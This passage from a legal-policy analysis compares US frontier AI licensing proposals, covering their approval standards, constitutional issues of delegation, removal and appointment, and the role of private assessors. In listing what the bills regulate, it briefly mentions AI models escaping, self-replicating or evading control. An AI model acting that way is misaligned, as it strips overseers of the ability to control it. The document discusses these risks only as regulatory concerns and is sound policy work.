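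| Training | The highest capabilities intended, and why they are safe; a theory predicting how capabilities will develop; a plan for surprises, including a full halt; a computing budget and schedule; protection against the model escaping; a plan for who learns what, and when; detection of unauthorized access |
| Holding weights | Knowledge of customers' real identities; prevention of theft; limits on access to those with permits; how dangerous the weights are |
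| Deployment | Evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as intended; traceability; prevention of use in places without adequate AI safety laws; control of later modifications; monitoring and shutdown; the danger that the system could advance AI or spread by itself; direct risks such as bioweapons and hacking |

For all four permits, the agency would also score the applicant's plan for insurance or other ways of mitigating risk, its plan for detecting and reporting incidents, and its "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities". It would score the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness to successfully execute the plans" as well. The forecasting factor would favor companies that have trained frontier models before, because a newcomer has no past forecasts to show.

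The act leaves the agency to write rules on how to score applications and what score they need for approval. The agency could also require certain precautions, including outside audits, penetration tests (in which hired hackers try to break in), limits on computing power, watermarks and insurance. If it did not require a precaution on the list, it would have to explain why.

Mowshowitz called the rubrics a great start but disliked adding up points. If the agency scored ten items out of ten points each and required a total of 70, for example, an applicant with no protection against theft of its model weights could still pass by earning 70 of the other 90 points. The agency could prevent this by setting a minimum score for each item, which would bring the rubrics close to the clear requirements that Mowshowitz preferred. He also worried that a developer might spend heavily on an AI system without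 knowing what score would let it proceed.

The fast-track form uses categories instead of scores. Besides the uses already mentioned, it covers self-driving cars, search engines and tools for finding mineral deposits. Categories are quick to apply, but Mowshowitz and Jules Robins, who read the act at his request, both had doubts about relying on a declared use. For example, the best way for a developer to predict supply and demand might be to use a model that forecasts the whole Earth system. Mowshowitz would have offered easy waivers for work that cannot create new dangers. That suits the act's purpose better, but the agency would have to investigate applicants' claims, which would slow the fast track somewhat.

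Models with published weights do badly on the deployment rubrics. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot trace its users, keep it out of particular countries, control later changes or shut it down, and other people can train away its safe behavior. Mowshowitz counted failures on five of the eight deployment considerations. The act still requires the agency to weigh the risks and benefits of open release fairly and forbids automatic determinations. Mowshowitz thought this evasive, because any reasonable rubrics would lead the agency to refuse a "high-concern" open model. The provision could also lead to litigation. If the agency refused every open model, an applicant could argue that it had adopted the automatic rule the act forbids, even if each refusal followed from the scores.

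For the most dangerous systems, the act has a name but no definition. The agency would have 12 months to define an "extremely high-concern" system and 30 months to write the deployment requirements. It would consider whether:

- the architecture is fundamentally safe;
- mathematical proofs show that the system is robustly aligned;
- the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, to replicate by itself, or to speed up science enough to threaten national security.

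Mowshowitz expected that no system belonging in this category could meet those tests with known methods. The category would therefore be a ban in practice, and the agency would decide its scope later.

### Private audits in the 2025 model act

The Center for AI Policy (2025) described a simpler standard when it announced its second model act. Before getting a deployment permit, a developer would need independent auditors to confirm that it had adequate safeguards against catastrophic outcomes. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could require additional safeguards before issuing the permit.

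The group's summary mentions minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks at AI data centers, but no points or reputation factor. Two auditors could still apply "adequate safeguards" very differently unless the agency specified what to test and what result counts as a pass.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that developers who pick their own safety auditors create a conflict of interest. It proposes requiring liability insurance instead, so that insurers put their own capital behind their assessments. This would appeal to a drafter because an agency can easily verify that a policy is in force. But the insurer would then set much of the real standard through its prices and terms, and it can lose no more than its capital, however large the catastrophe.

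### Benefits against catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act

The central term in the FRONTIER Act's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The assessor must consider the probability and magnitude of both the benefits and the risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident that involves weapons assistance, certain unsupervised crimes or a model evading control.

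The simplest way to read this definition is as a comparison of expected values, in which each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. If the only possible catastrophe would cost $500 billion and the model's expected benefits are $5 billion, the developer must keep the chance of catastrophe below 1 percent. If the expected benefits are $100 billion, the limit rises to 20 percent. On this reading, the law would allow a much higher risk of catastrophe from a model expected to be very useful. The definition does not specify the period over which to count benefits, whether a company's profits count, or how to compare money with lives.

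The definition also leaves out the cost of precautions. In negligence law, courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, a test from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, the developer of a very beneficial model could skip a cheap precaution and still have an acceptable level of mitigation. A drafter could fix this by also requiring every precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

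Balancing tests already exist in licensing. Under federal pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency decides whether a product poses an unreasonable risk, taking into account economic, social and environmental costs and benefits. The agency makes that judgment itself for each product. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would instead apply the balancing test when licensing assessors, and the assessors would apply it to very large developers.

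### What an assessor must show

An organization seeking an assessor's license would submit a plan to the Under Secretary covering its benchmarks and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrective action, how it will keep up with technical change, its subcontractors, and the qualifications of the people doing the work. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve acceptable levels of mitigation.

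Nobody could meet this standard if it were taken literally. An assessor can recommend a fix but cannot make the developer adopt it, so the assessor's plan cannot "ensure" anything about a model. The agency would probably read "ensure" less strictly, but "reasonably designed to determine whether" would describe what an assessor can do. The findings are also minimums. The bill introduces them with "including", so regulations could add others, and no clause requires the Under Secretary to license an applicant that satisfies them all.

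The bill is firmer about revocation. The Under Secretary must revoke a license on finding that:

- the assessor's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the assessor has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change has compromised its independence;
- models it verified fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
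- it has not complied with its duties under the bill's section on verification.

When a model fails, its assessor can keep its license only by showing that its report identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the model failed because the developer did not make that correction. This is harsh, because a careful assessor that missed a danger nobody could have detected would have no defense. Assessors would have good reason to list every conceivable weakness and recommend a fix for each, which could make their reports less useful. A defense for assessors that used the best available methods would reduce this incentive.

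The assessor judges adequacy only for very large developers. For other large developers, the auditor certifies only that the company follows its own published framework, according to *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation. A company with a weak framework could pass that audit, although the Under Secretary's regulations would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

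Assessors would report at least every six months. A very large developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended corrections, and the assessor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The verification section sets penalties for developers that fail to hire an assessor, give it access or file reports, but none for rejecting the assessor's advice. The earlier discussion draft had a similar design. *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described that draft as relying on private audits after training, with no pre-market review or licensing.

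### The tests in the two Senate bills

The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act comes closest to setting a conventional safety test. The Under Secretary would design an evaluation for developers to run on their own models and write standardized rubrics for judging whether the results show sufficient safeguards. These rubrics are much narrower than the scoring system in the 2024 model act because they cover only test results on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The Under Secretary "may prohibit" deployment after determining that a model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks of those kinds to national security.

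The evaluation's baseline for added risk is a person's ability to create such a threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". Even if a rival already sells an equally capable model, the agency would compare the new model with a world in which neither exists. To measure the additional harm from each release, Congress would have to include models already on the market in the baseline.

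The Risk Evaluation Act requires developers to cooperate with its testing program but sets no criteria for approval. The Energy Department would test for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents" and give the developer a formal report on the risks it found. It would also develop recommendations on containment and mitigation, but the bill does not require anyone to follow them.

The criteria would come later, in the Energy Secretary's plan for permanent oversight. The definition of an adverse incident suggests they could be broad. It covers loss of control and threats to infrastructure, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". If the criteria were that broad, a license could depend on a model's effect on the labor market, which would be very different from basing it on weapons tests.

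### One application under six texts

Suppose a very large developer wants to release a new model. The model did well in testing and gave no meaningful help with weapons. But the company's security is so poor that an employee could copy the weights without anyone noticing. The agency's staff also distrust the company, which has filed incident reports late and whose chief executive has criticized the agency in public.

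None of the six texts would clearly require the agency to approve the release.

| Text | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | No answer | Security is not among the four programs, unless it is part of risk management; no rule on refusal |
| 2024 model act | Permits refusal | Security and reputation both affect the score, and the act sets no passing score |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Probably permits refusal, on security alone | The agency must find an insufficiently mitigated risk; reputation is not a ground |
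| 2025 model act | Permits the agency to withhold the permit | It may require more safeguards first; the sponsor's summary mentions no reputation factor |
| Risk Evaluation Act | No approval to refuse | The developer may deploy if it participates and supplies what the department requests |
| FRONTIER Act | No approval to refuse | The assessor would report the weakness; only an emergency order could suspend the model |

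Under the 2024 model act, the developer could get different decisions on different permits. It would score well on evidence of alignment for its deployment permit, but badly on protection against theft for its hardware and weights permits. It might therefore get permission to deploy a model whose weights it had no permission to hold. A drafter could avoid this by making the weights permit a condition of the deployment permit.

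The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act is harder to apply to poorly secured weights. It requires developers to follow federal cybersecurity standards for protecting weights, and the Under Secretary must check compliance during a review. Noncompliance carries a fine of up to $1 million a day, but the bill does not list it as a reason to prohibit deployment. To prohibit deployment over poor security, the agency would have to argue that a thief could remove the model's safeguards, leaving its biological or cyber risks insufficiently mitigated. The argument is plausible because the prohibition clause refers to risks that the model "poses" and is not limited to its answers in a test. The developer would reply that the bill deals with security separately and sets its own penalty for it. A one-line amendment could settle the dispute by making a serious security violation a ground for prohibition.

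Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's published framework must explain how the developer secures unreleased weights, and the developer must comply with the framework. If the developer promised strong security and did not provide it, the Attorney General could seek penalties and an injunction. Enforcing the framework this way might fix the problem, but the developer could release the model in the meantime.

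### Nondelegation and the intelligible principle

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine prevents Congress from handing that power to an agency, though in practice the doctrine lets Congress delegate broadly. The intelligible-principle test dates from *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), and the Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for failing it in only two cases, both in 1935. In one of them, *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had let the President ban shipments of oil produced above state quotas without telling him when to do so.

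The Supreme Court has upheld much looser licensing standards than those in the AI bills. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), it accepted Congress's instruction that the Federal Communications Commission grant broadcast licenses according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it upheld an instruction to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", but added that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power.

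In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the challengers argued that the commission's charge on carriers to fund telephone and internet subsidies was a tax, so Congress had to set a rate or a cap. The Court disagreed, six to three, holding that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its power. The telephone statute did so by describing who should benefit and what kinds of service could qualify, and by requiring funding to be "sufficient", which the majority read as setting both a minimum and a maximum.

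The AI standards would very likely pass. "Insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security from five named sources is a narrower standard than the public interest. The FRONTIER Act specifies what officials should compare and defines the catastrophes that count. The 2024 model act is more vulnerable to challenge because it covers four stages of development and leaves much to the agency. But its stated purpose of reducing major security risks and its long list of factors should together be enough under current law. Its weakest part is the undefined category of extremely high-concern systems, although the act also specifies what the agency should consider there.

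This prediction may not hold, because some justices want to tighten the nondelegation doctrine. The three dissenters in *Consumers' Research* would have found the telephone statute unconstitutional. A drafter can easily guard against a change in the doctrine by stating in the statute which harms count and what finding justifies refusing a license, and by leaving only technical measurements to regulations.

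### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly authorized the Environmental Protection Agency to push electricity generation from coal toward cleaner sources under a little-used section of the Clean Air Act. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court similarly rejected an attempt to cancel about $430 billion in student debt under a law that let the Education Secretary "waive or modify" loan rules.

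An express licensing statute would answer most of this objection. The agencies in those cases had claimed broad powers based on general or old statutory language. If Congress writes that nobody may deploy a covered model without a permit and names the agency that grants it, the authorization is clear, however important the industry is.

Gaps in a statute can bring the problem back. The FRONTIER Act requires regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This probably refers to corrective action by assessors, because only they hold licenses and the clause appears in a subsection on overseeing them. If the Commerce Department used the clause to make developers change their models before release, a developer would argue that Congress would not have granted power over the whole industry through an item in a rulemaking list, and a court would probably agree. Trahan's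 revised bill would remove the doubt by expressly granting the power to order better safeguards, if its text matches the press description.

The 2024 model act includes a clause, reproduced by Mowshowitz, that is meant to satisfy the major questions doctrine. Congress would declare its intent to let the agency reduce major security risks with all the methods described in the act, and the agency would be "expressly authorized to make policy judgments regarding which safety measures are necessary". A court should give this some weight for permits, audits and other measures that appear in the act. It would have much less weight for other measures, because the clause refers only to methods "described in this Act". However, the more broadly Congress describes the agency's power in order to satisfy the major questions doctrine, the more guidance the nondelegation doctrine may require.

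The doctrine would matter far more to an administration that controlled releases without a licensing statute. *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's nominally voluntary arrangements, adopted after Anthropic's Mythos model showed advanced cybersecurity abilities, amount to a de facto licensing regime. The government could reply to these critics that developers cooperate by choice. If a developer refused, the government would need statutory authority to compel it.

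### Reputation, favoritism and retaliation

The reputation factor in the 2024 model act is the easiest criterion to attack. Mowshowitz took it to mean that following the rules would not entitle a company to a permit, because officials could refuse an applicant that had annoyed them or made them uncomfortable. He thought it could lead officials to deny Elon Musk a permit or to shut out newcomers generally.

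The factor covers an applicant's reputation and willingness "to successfully execute the plans" in its application. If the quoted words apply to reputation as well as willingness, the factor is narrower, and the agency could consider only whether the company is known for carrying out its safety plans. The agency could adopt this reading in its rules, but officials would still have to decide whose opinion of the company counts.

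Courts have heard claims that officials used broad licensing discretion to discriminate or show favoritism. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco required the supervisors' consent to run a laundry in a wooden building. The supervisors had refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved nearly all non-Chinese applicants, and the Supreme Court found unlawful discrimination. In *Hornsby v. Allen* (1964), a woman denied a liquor license in Atlanta alleged that she had met every requirement and that licenses depended on the favor of local aldermen. The Fifth Circuit held that due process required the city to use ascertainable standards. An AI company that lost to a politically connected rival could make a similar complaint of favoritism.

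To claim retaliation under the First Amendment, an applicant would have to show that it engaged in protected speech, such as criticizing the agency, and that this speech was a motivating factor in the refusal. Under *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), the government can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. In that case, a school board cited a teacher's lack of tact when it declined to rehire him after he called a radio station about a new dress code. A "reputation" criterion would give an AI agency the same kind of reason for refusing a license, because it could cover both late incident reports and hostile interviews.

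In the worked application, the agency could defend a refusal for weak security fairly easily under *Mt. Healthy* by showing that it would refuse any company with unguarded weights. If its score sheet also had a low mark for reputation, the developer's lawyers would want to know who gave the mark and why, so a factor meant to add useful information could put a sound decision at risk.

Regulators have legitimate reasons to consider an applicant's history. The Atomic Energy Act and the Communications Act both let them judge a license applicant partly on character, and a company that has lied about test results is a worse risk than one that has not. A drafter can cover most of these concerns with a list of facts: proven violations, false statements to the government, and missed reporting deadlines within a set number of years. The late reports in the example would then count against the developer,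 but the chief executive's interviews would not.

### Fixed conditions and open discretion

Mowshowitz argued both sides of the choice between rules and judgment. He wrote that companies can game any technical requirement, especially with lawyers to help. If the agency may not consider whether a developer is reckless or acting in bad faith, its rules must be strict enough to be safe even for the worst developer, and therefore stricter for everyone. Officials with discretion could impose lighter requirements on careful companies and respond to dangers that no rule anticipated.

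He argued against discretion because somebody has to decide whom to trust, and officials may favor insiders or come under the industry's influence. He added that a company cannot plan if it does not know what will be enough for approval. He came to favor a well-defined set of safety and security requirements for permits, while leaving the agency broad power to impose temporary barriers and update thresholds. Robins, who liked the act more, also thought its success depended heavily on top officials embracing its spirit.

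Fixed conditions are easier to defend in court than open discretion. A rule requiring that weights be encrypted and that two employees approve any copy gives fair notice, leaves little room for favoritism and is simple for a judge to review. If the statute also provides that the agency "shall issue" a license when the conditions are met, a developer that meets them has a claim of entitlement, which strengthens its right to a fair procedure. A statute that gave the agency open discretion would probably survive a nondelegation challenge, but the agency would then have to defend each refusal individually and explain why that applicant failed when another passed.

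Conditions set in regulations, however, are easier to change than those written into the statute, although the agency must normally propose the change and take comments first. Congress would have to amend a statutory condition, and a requirement that was sensible for 2026 models could be useless or harmful two years later.

The 2024 model act tries to speed this up further, in a way that would weaken Congress's control. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a new rule by joint resolution, and the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form without new legislation. The model act would treat a rule as substantially different if one material threshold or consequence changed by at least 20 percent. If Congress canceled a rule with a passing score of 70, the agency could reissue it with a passing score of 84. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology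 policy group, objected that the section was an attempt to get around Congress and the courts. Mowshowitz, who defended much of the act, agreed about this clause and would have deleted it.

Nuclear licensing deals with uncertainty in another way, by requiring different findings at different stages. The Atomic Energy Commission allowed a company to start building an experimental reactor near Detroit before deciding whether it could run safely. Unions argued that the commission would hesitate to refuse an operating license once the company had spent so much. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld the construction permit because the commission still had to make a full safety finding before operation, and the company was building at its own risk.

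A frontier AI statute could require separate permits for training and deployment. A training permit would depend on fixed conditions that an agency can check in advance, such as security, monitoring and a plan for stopping the run. The agency would make the harder judgment about the model's dangers at the deployment stage, when it has test results. The statute should state that a training permit creates no right to deploy, so that a developer could not argue for approval on the ground that it had already spent money on training.

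## Choosing who decides

Each of these standards leaves some judgment to whoever applies it. The proposals give that job to different people, from a cabinet secretary to a randomly chosen panel, and two proposals rely partly on private companies. The Constitution limits the choice by restricting who may appoint or fire federal officials and how much public power Congress may give to people outside the government.

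| Text | Who decides | How they get the job | Who inside the government can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Independent oversight body | Not specified | Not specified |
| 2024 model act | Panels of three "AI Judges" | The agency's head, whom the Senate confirms, appoints them | An appeals board |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety | The President appoints, the Senate confirms | The Secretary of Commerce |
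| 2025 model act | Frontier AI Administration, after a private audit | Not in the sponsor's summary | Not in the sponsor's summary |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Secretary of Energy, who tests but does not approve | The President appoints, the Senate confirms | The President |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, on assessors' licenses | The Secretary of Commerce appoints | No express clause |
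| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, on emergency orders | The President appoints, the Senate confirms | The President |

The two model acts would each create a new agency, while the three bills would use existing departments. Mowshowitz asked someone who knows the inner workings of government to read the 2024 act, and that person's one big objection was to creating a new agency. An existing agency already has managers, experts and enforcement staff. Mowshowitz thought the question was open, because a new agency might move faster, build its own culture and attract better people.

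The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would put its review office in the Commerce Department and require eight named agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, to each lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The office would therefore have people who understand nuclear and cyber weapons from the start, but it would regularly lose them as they returned to their own agencies.

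### Removal and *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework does not specify whom its "independent" body should be independent of. Congress can require independence from the AI industry, but a Supreme Court decision of June 29, 2026 mostly prevents it from requiring independence from the President.

Federal law had let the President remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for cause, such as neglect of duty. President Trump removed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without relying on such a cause, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the restriction was unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which Congress had relied on to protect the heads of dozens of commissions.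 According to DLA Piper's summary (2026), the majority reasoned that Article II gives the executive power to the President and makes him responsible for the faithful execution of the laws, so he must be able to supervise and remove the officers who use that power.

The Court decided only the FTC's case, but it treated writing binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in the government's name as executive powers. An AI licensing body would need at least the first two. If it were a commission whose members the President could fire only for cause, courts would almost certainly strike down that protection.

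On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case. On either reading, the decision does little to protect an AI commission, which would have no such tradition.

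If Congress added the protection anyway, a court would probably not strike down the whole statute. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court cut a similar clause out of the law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and left the bureau running under a director whom the President could fire. The risk is political, because Congress might grant sweeping powers expecting an independent body to use them and then find that the White House controls them. The Congressional Research Service notes Justice Gorsuch's point that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take such powers back. A drafter writing a new statute can avoid this risk by granting only the powers that Congress would trust to any President.

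### Commissions, quorums and advisers

Congress can still require Senate confirmation and regulate how an agency acts. For multimember bodies, the Congressional Research Service suggests a quorum rule, which sets the minimum number of members present, and a supermajority voting rule. On a commission with three members from the President's party and two from the other, requiring four votes would prevent either party from acting alone.

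The effect of a quorum rule depends on what happens to new models when the commission cannot act. If the commission has only a power to stop models, they would stay on the market. A President who wanted no AI regulation could then get that result by firing enough commissioners to break the quorum and nominating no replacements. Under a true license, the same firings would keep new models off the market, because none could be released without the commission's approval.

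The Court also left room for bodies that work for Congress. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice Roberts as writing that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". An independent laboratory that tested models and reported to Congress might qualify if developers took part voluntarily. If the laboratory could compel a company to hand over model weights, it would be carrying out a federal mandate against a private party, which the majority regards as executive power.

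### Appointment under *Lucia* and *Arthrex*

The Appointments Clause of the Constitution divides federal officials who hold significant authority into principal and inferior officers. The President appoints principal officers with the Senate's consent. Inferior officers work under the supervision of someone the Senate has confirmed, and Congress may give the power to appoint them to the President alone, a court or the head of a department. The clause does not cover ordinary employees.

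An administrative law judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission fined Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, $300,000 and barred him from the industry. Commission staff had selected the judge. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the judge was an officer of the United States, because he held a continuing position and had significant discretion in running trials, so the commission itself had to appoint him. Lucia got a new hearing before someone else. If staff at an AI agency selected its judges in the same way, the agency might have to rehear the case of every developer that had objected in time.

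The 2024 model act seems to avoid the Appointments Clause problem. According to Mowshowitz, the President would appoint the Administrator with Senate confirmation, and the Administrator would appoint the AI Judges, who are human. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court treated a freestanding agency as a department for this purpose, so the head of a separate AI agency could make these appointments. If Congress moved the agency into the Commerce Department, the Secretary would have to make them.

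The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act lets the Under Secretary appoint the office's "officers and employees". This provision works for staff who only advise. But if the Under Secretary appointed someone to conduct hearings on prohibited models, a developer could object under *Lucia* because an Under Secretary is not the head of a department.

Before *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), panels of patent judges appointed by the Secretary of Commerce could cancel a patent, and nobody above them in the executive branch could review the decision. After one panel ruled against Arthrex, a maker of medical devices, the Supreme Court held, five to four, that inferior officers could not make such a final decision for the executive branch. The Court remedied this by letting the Director of the Patent Office, whom the Senate confirms, review the panels' decisions.

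The 2024 model act has a similar structure, with an appeals board above the panels. Mowshowitz describes the board as fixed and able to consider issues afresh, and says a company may go to court after the board rules. His account does not cover how the board's members are appointed or whether the Administrator can overrule them. Unless the Senate confirms the members, the act needs a clause that lets the Administrator review any decision of a panel or the board. The clause must cover permits granted as well as refused, because a grant is just as final and the company that receives it will not appeal.

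*Arthrex* affects the two Commerce Department bills differently. It is no obstacle to the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, because the Senate confirms the Under Secretary and the Secretary can "confirm or change" a prohibition. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who must therefore be an inferior officer. But the bill lets the Under Secretary license assessors and has no clause that lets the Secretary reverse a decision.

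A court would probably uphold that arrangement, because the Secretary can fire the Under Secretary at will. But when the Supreme Court held in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) that the members of a panel on preventive health care were inferior officers, it relied on the Health Secretary's power to review their recommendations as well as his power to remove them. One sentence making licensing decisions subject to the Secretary's review would remove the doubt.

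### Random panels and the public-interest deputy

Drawing panels at random makes it harder for a company or a politician to steer an application to a friendly judge. Mowshowitz worried that it would also make outcomes random, which he thought would be bad for business and safety. He also saw no easy way to handle resubmitted applications.

His account gives the size of each panel but not the total number of judges. Suppose there are twelve, and on a borderline application five would vote to approve and seven to refuse. A random panel of three would approve it 36 percent of the time. If the company could resubmit the same application to a newly drawn panel, its chance of approval within two attempts would be about 60 percent, even though most of the judges oppose it. Sending resubmissions back to the first panel would remove the incentive to try again.

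The act also has an official whose job is to push toward caution. This description relies on a brief comment by Jules Robins, which Mowshowitz quotes, and not on the clause itself. Robins praised the act for giving a second person in the agency legal standing to contest a head who is not careful enough. That person is apparently the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, and Robins later complains that confidentiality rules could stop the deputy.

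Licensing agencies are normally biased toward approval, because a rejected applicant will appeal, but no one in the proceeding has a reason to object when the agency approves something dangerous. Mowshowitz made a related criticism of the act's appeals process, arguing that it gives a company several attempts when the priority should be never to approve a model in error. The deputy's role partly addresses his criticism.

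For the deputy's role to work, the statute has to state the deputy's right to appeal explicitly. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Newport News Shipbuilding* (1995), a Labor Department official tried to challenge a ruling that denied an injured worker full benefits. The Supreme Court rejected the attempt because the law let only a person "adversely affected or aggrieved" go to court, and it did not read those words to include a government official who disagreed with the outcome. Congress has explicitly granted such a right elsewhere, for example by letting the Office of Personnel Management ask a court to review rulings of the board that hears federal employees' appeals.

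Protecting the deputy from being fired is harder. The power to appoint an official normally includes the power to remove them, so an Administrator who chose the deputy could fire the deputy for objecting. If the President appointed the deputy instead, the President, not the Administrator, could fire the deputy, and could presumably also order the deputy to drop an appeal. Congress might try to protect the deputy as an inferior officer. The Supreme Court has twice allowed limits on removing such officers, but the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have called those decisions into question.

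### Insulation without job protection

Under *Slaughter* and *Arthrex*, Congress can no longer let a neutral panel decide on a license and bar the President's appointees from intervening, but it can require them to intervene openly. The 2024 act's panels could decide first, and the statute could let the Administrator overrule them only in a signed, published decision that responds to their reasons. If an Administrator overruled a panel to help a favored company, the company's rivals, Congress and perhaps a court could then examine that decision.

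This kind of rule is much safer legally than a limit on firing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set generally applicable procedures for how agencies do their work. The rule is also weaker, since a President can replace the Administrator with someone willing to sign. It still seems the better choice for AI licensing, because a developer that loses its permit under an unconstitutional structure has ready grounds to sue, and the extra protection from a limit on firing would last only until a court removed it.

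The Energy Secretary and the Commerce Secretary present no such legal problem, because the President can already fire both. But neither is insulated from presidential pressure. A President who wanted a particular model released or suspended could tell the Secretary to do it, and the developer would have to rely on the criteria and the courts for protection.

### Private assessors and the horseracing cases

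The President cannot fire a private assessor, which makes assessors the most insulated people in any of these proposals. But the Constitution limits how much they can decide, and a private body may help an agency only if it stays subordinate to it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a new law under which industry boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission approved, rejected or changed them. The Court applied the same idea in *Consumers' Research*, the telephone-subsidy case, where a private company calculated the funding but the Federal Communications Commission made the decisions.

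A legal challenge to the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 tested how subordinate a private regulator must be to a government agency. Congress let a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the FTC's oversight. The Fifth Circuit held the law unconstitutional in 2022 because the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the rules itself.

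That satisfied the courts on rulemaking, but they split over enforcement. The Authority could investigate, issue subpoenas, search stables, impose sanctions and sue, and the FTC could review a sanction only afterwards. The Sixth Circuit (2023) and the Eighth Circuit (2024) rejected the challenges, partly because the FTC could write rules to control how the Authority used those powers. The Fifth Circuit (2024) held the enforcement provisions unconstitutional. In June 2025 the Supreme Court vacated all three judgments and told the courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*. A drafter would need to check the later rulings in each circuit, but an AI developer would probably make similar arguments.

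The FRONTIER Act gives its assessors much less power than the Authority had.

| Matter | The assessor | The government |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Proposes its own methods in a plan | Sets minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments; approves the plan |
| Timing | Decides how often to report, at least every six months | May demand an extra assessment at any time |
| Adequacy of safeguards | Gives a professional judgment and recommends corrections | Receives the report; has no general power to order the corrections |
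| Access to records | Asks the developer, which must cooperate | Seeks penalties or an injunction in court if it refuses |
| Violations | May refer them to federal and state attorneys general | Decides whether to sue |
| Imminent catastrophe | Must refer it to the Secretary | Decides whether to issue an emergency order |

An assessor under the FRONTIER Act cannot fine a developer, subpoena it or stop a model, so a private-delegation challenge would very likely fail. The assessor mainly affects the developer's reputation, because the developer must publish a redacted copy of each report. A licensed assessor is also immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

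Representative Trahan's revised bill could weaken this position if it lets federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Such an order would be acceptable if an official weighed the evidence before signing it. But if the statute made the assessor's recommendations binding unless an official intervened, the assessor would in effect be regulating the developer.

The 2025 model act is more open to legal challenge. In the process that the Center for AI Policy describes, the agency reviews the private audit, so the government has control when the auditor approves. But if the auditor refuses, the application may never reach a public official, and a private company could thus keep a model off the market. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit temporarily stopped the brokerage industry's private regulator from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange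 Commission had reviewed the decision. The model act could avoid a similar ruling by letting developers appeal an auditor's refusal to the agency.

### Conflict-of-interest rules and recruitment

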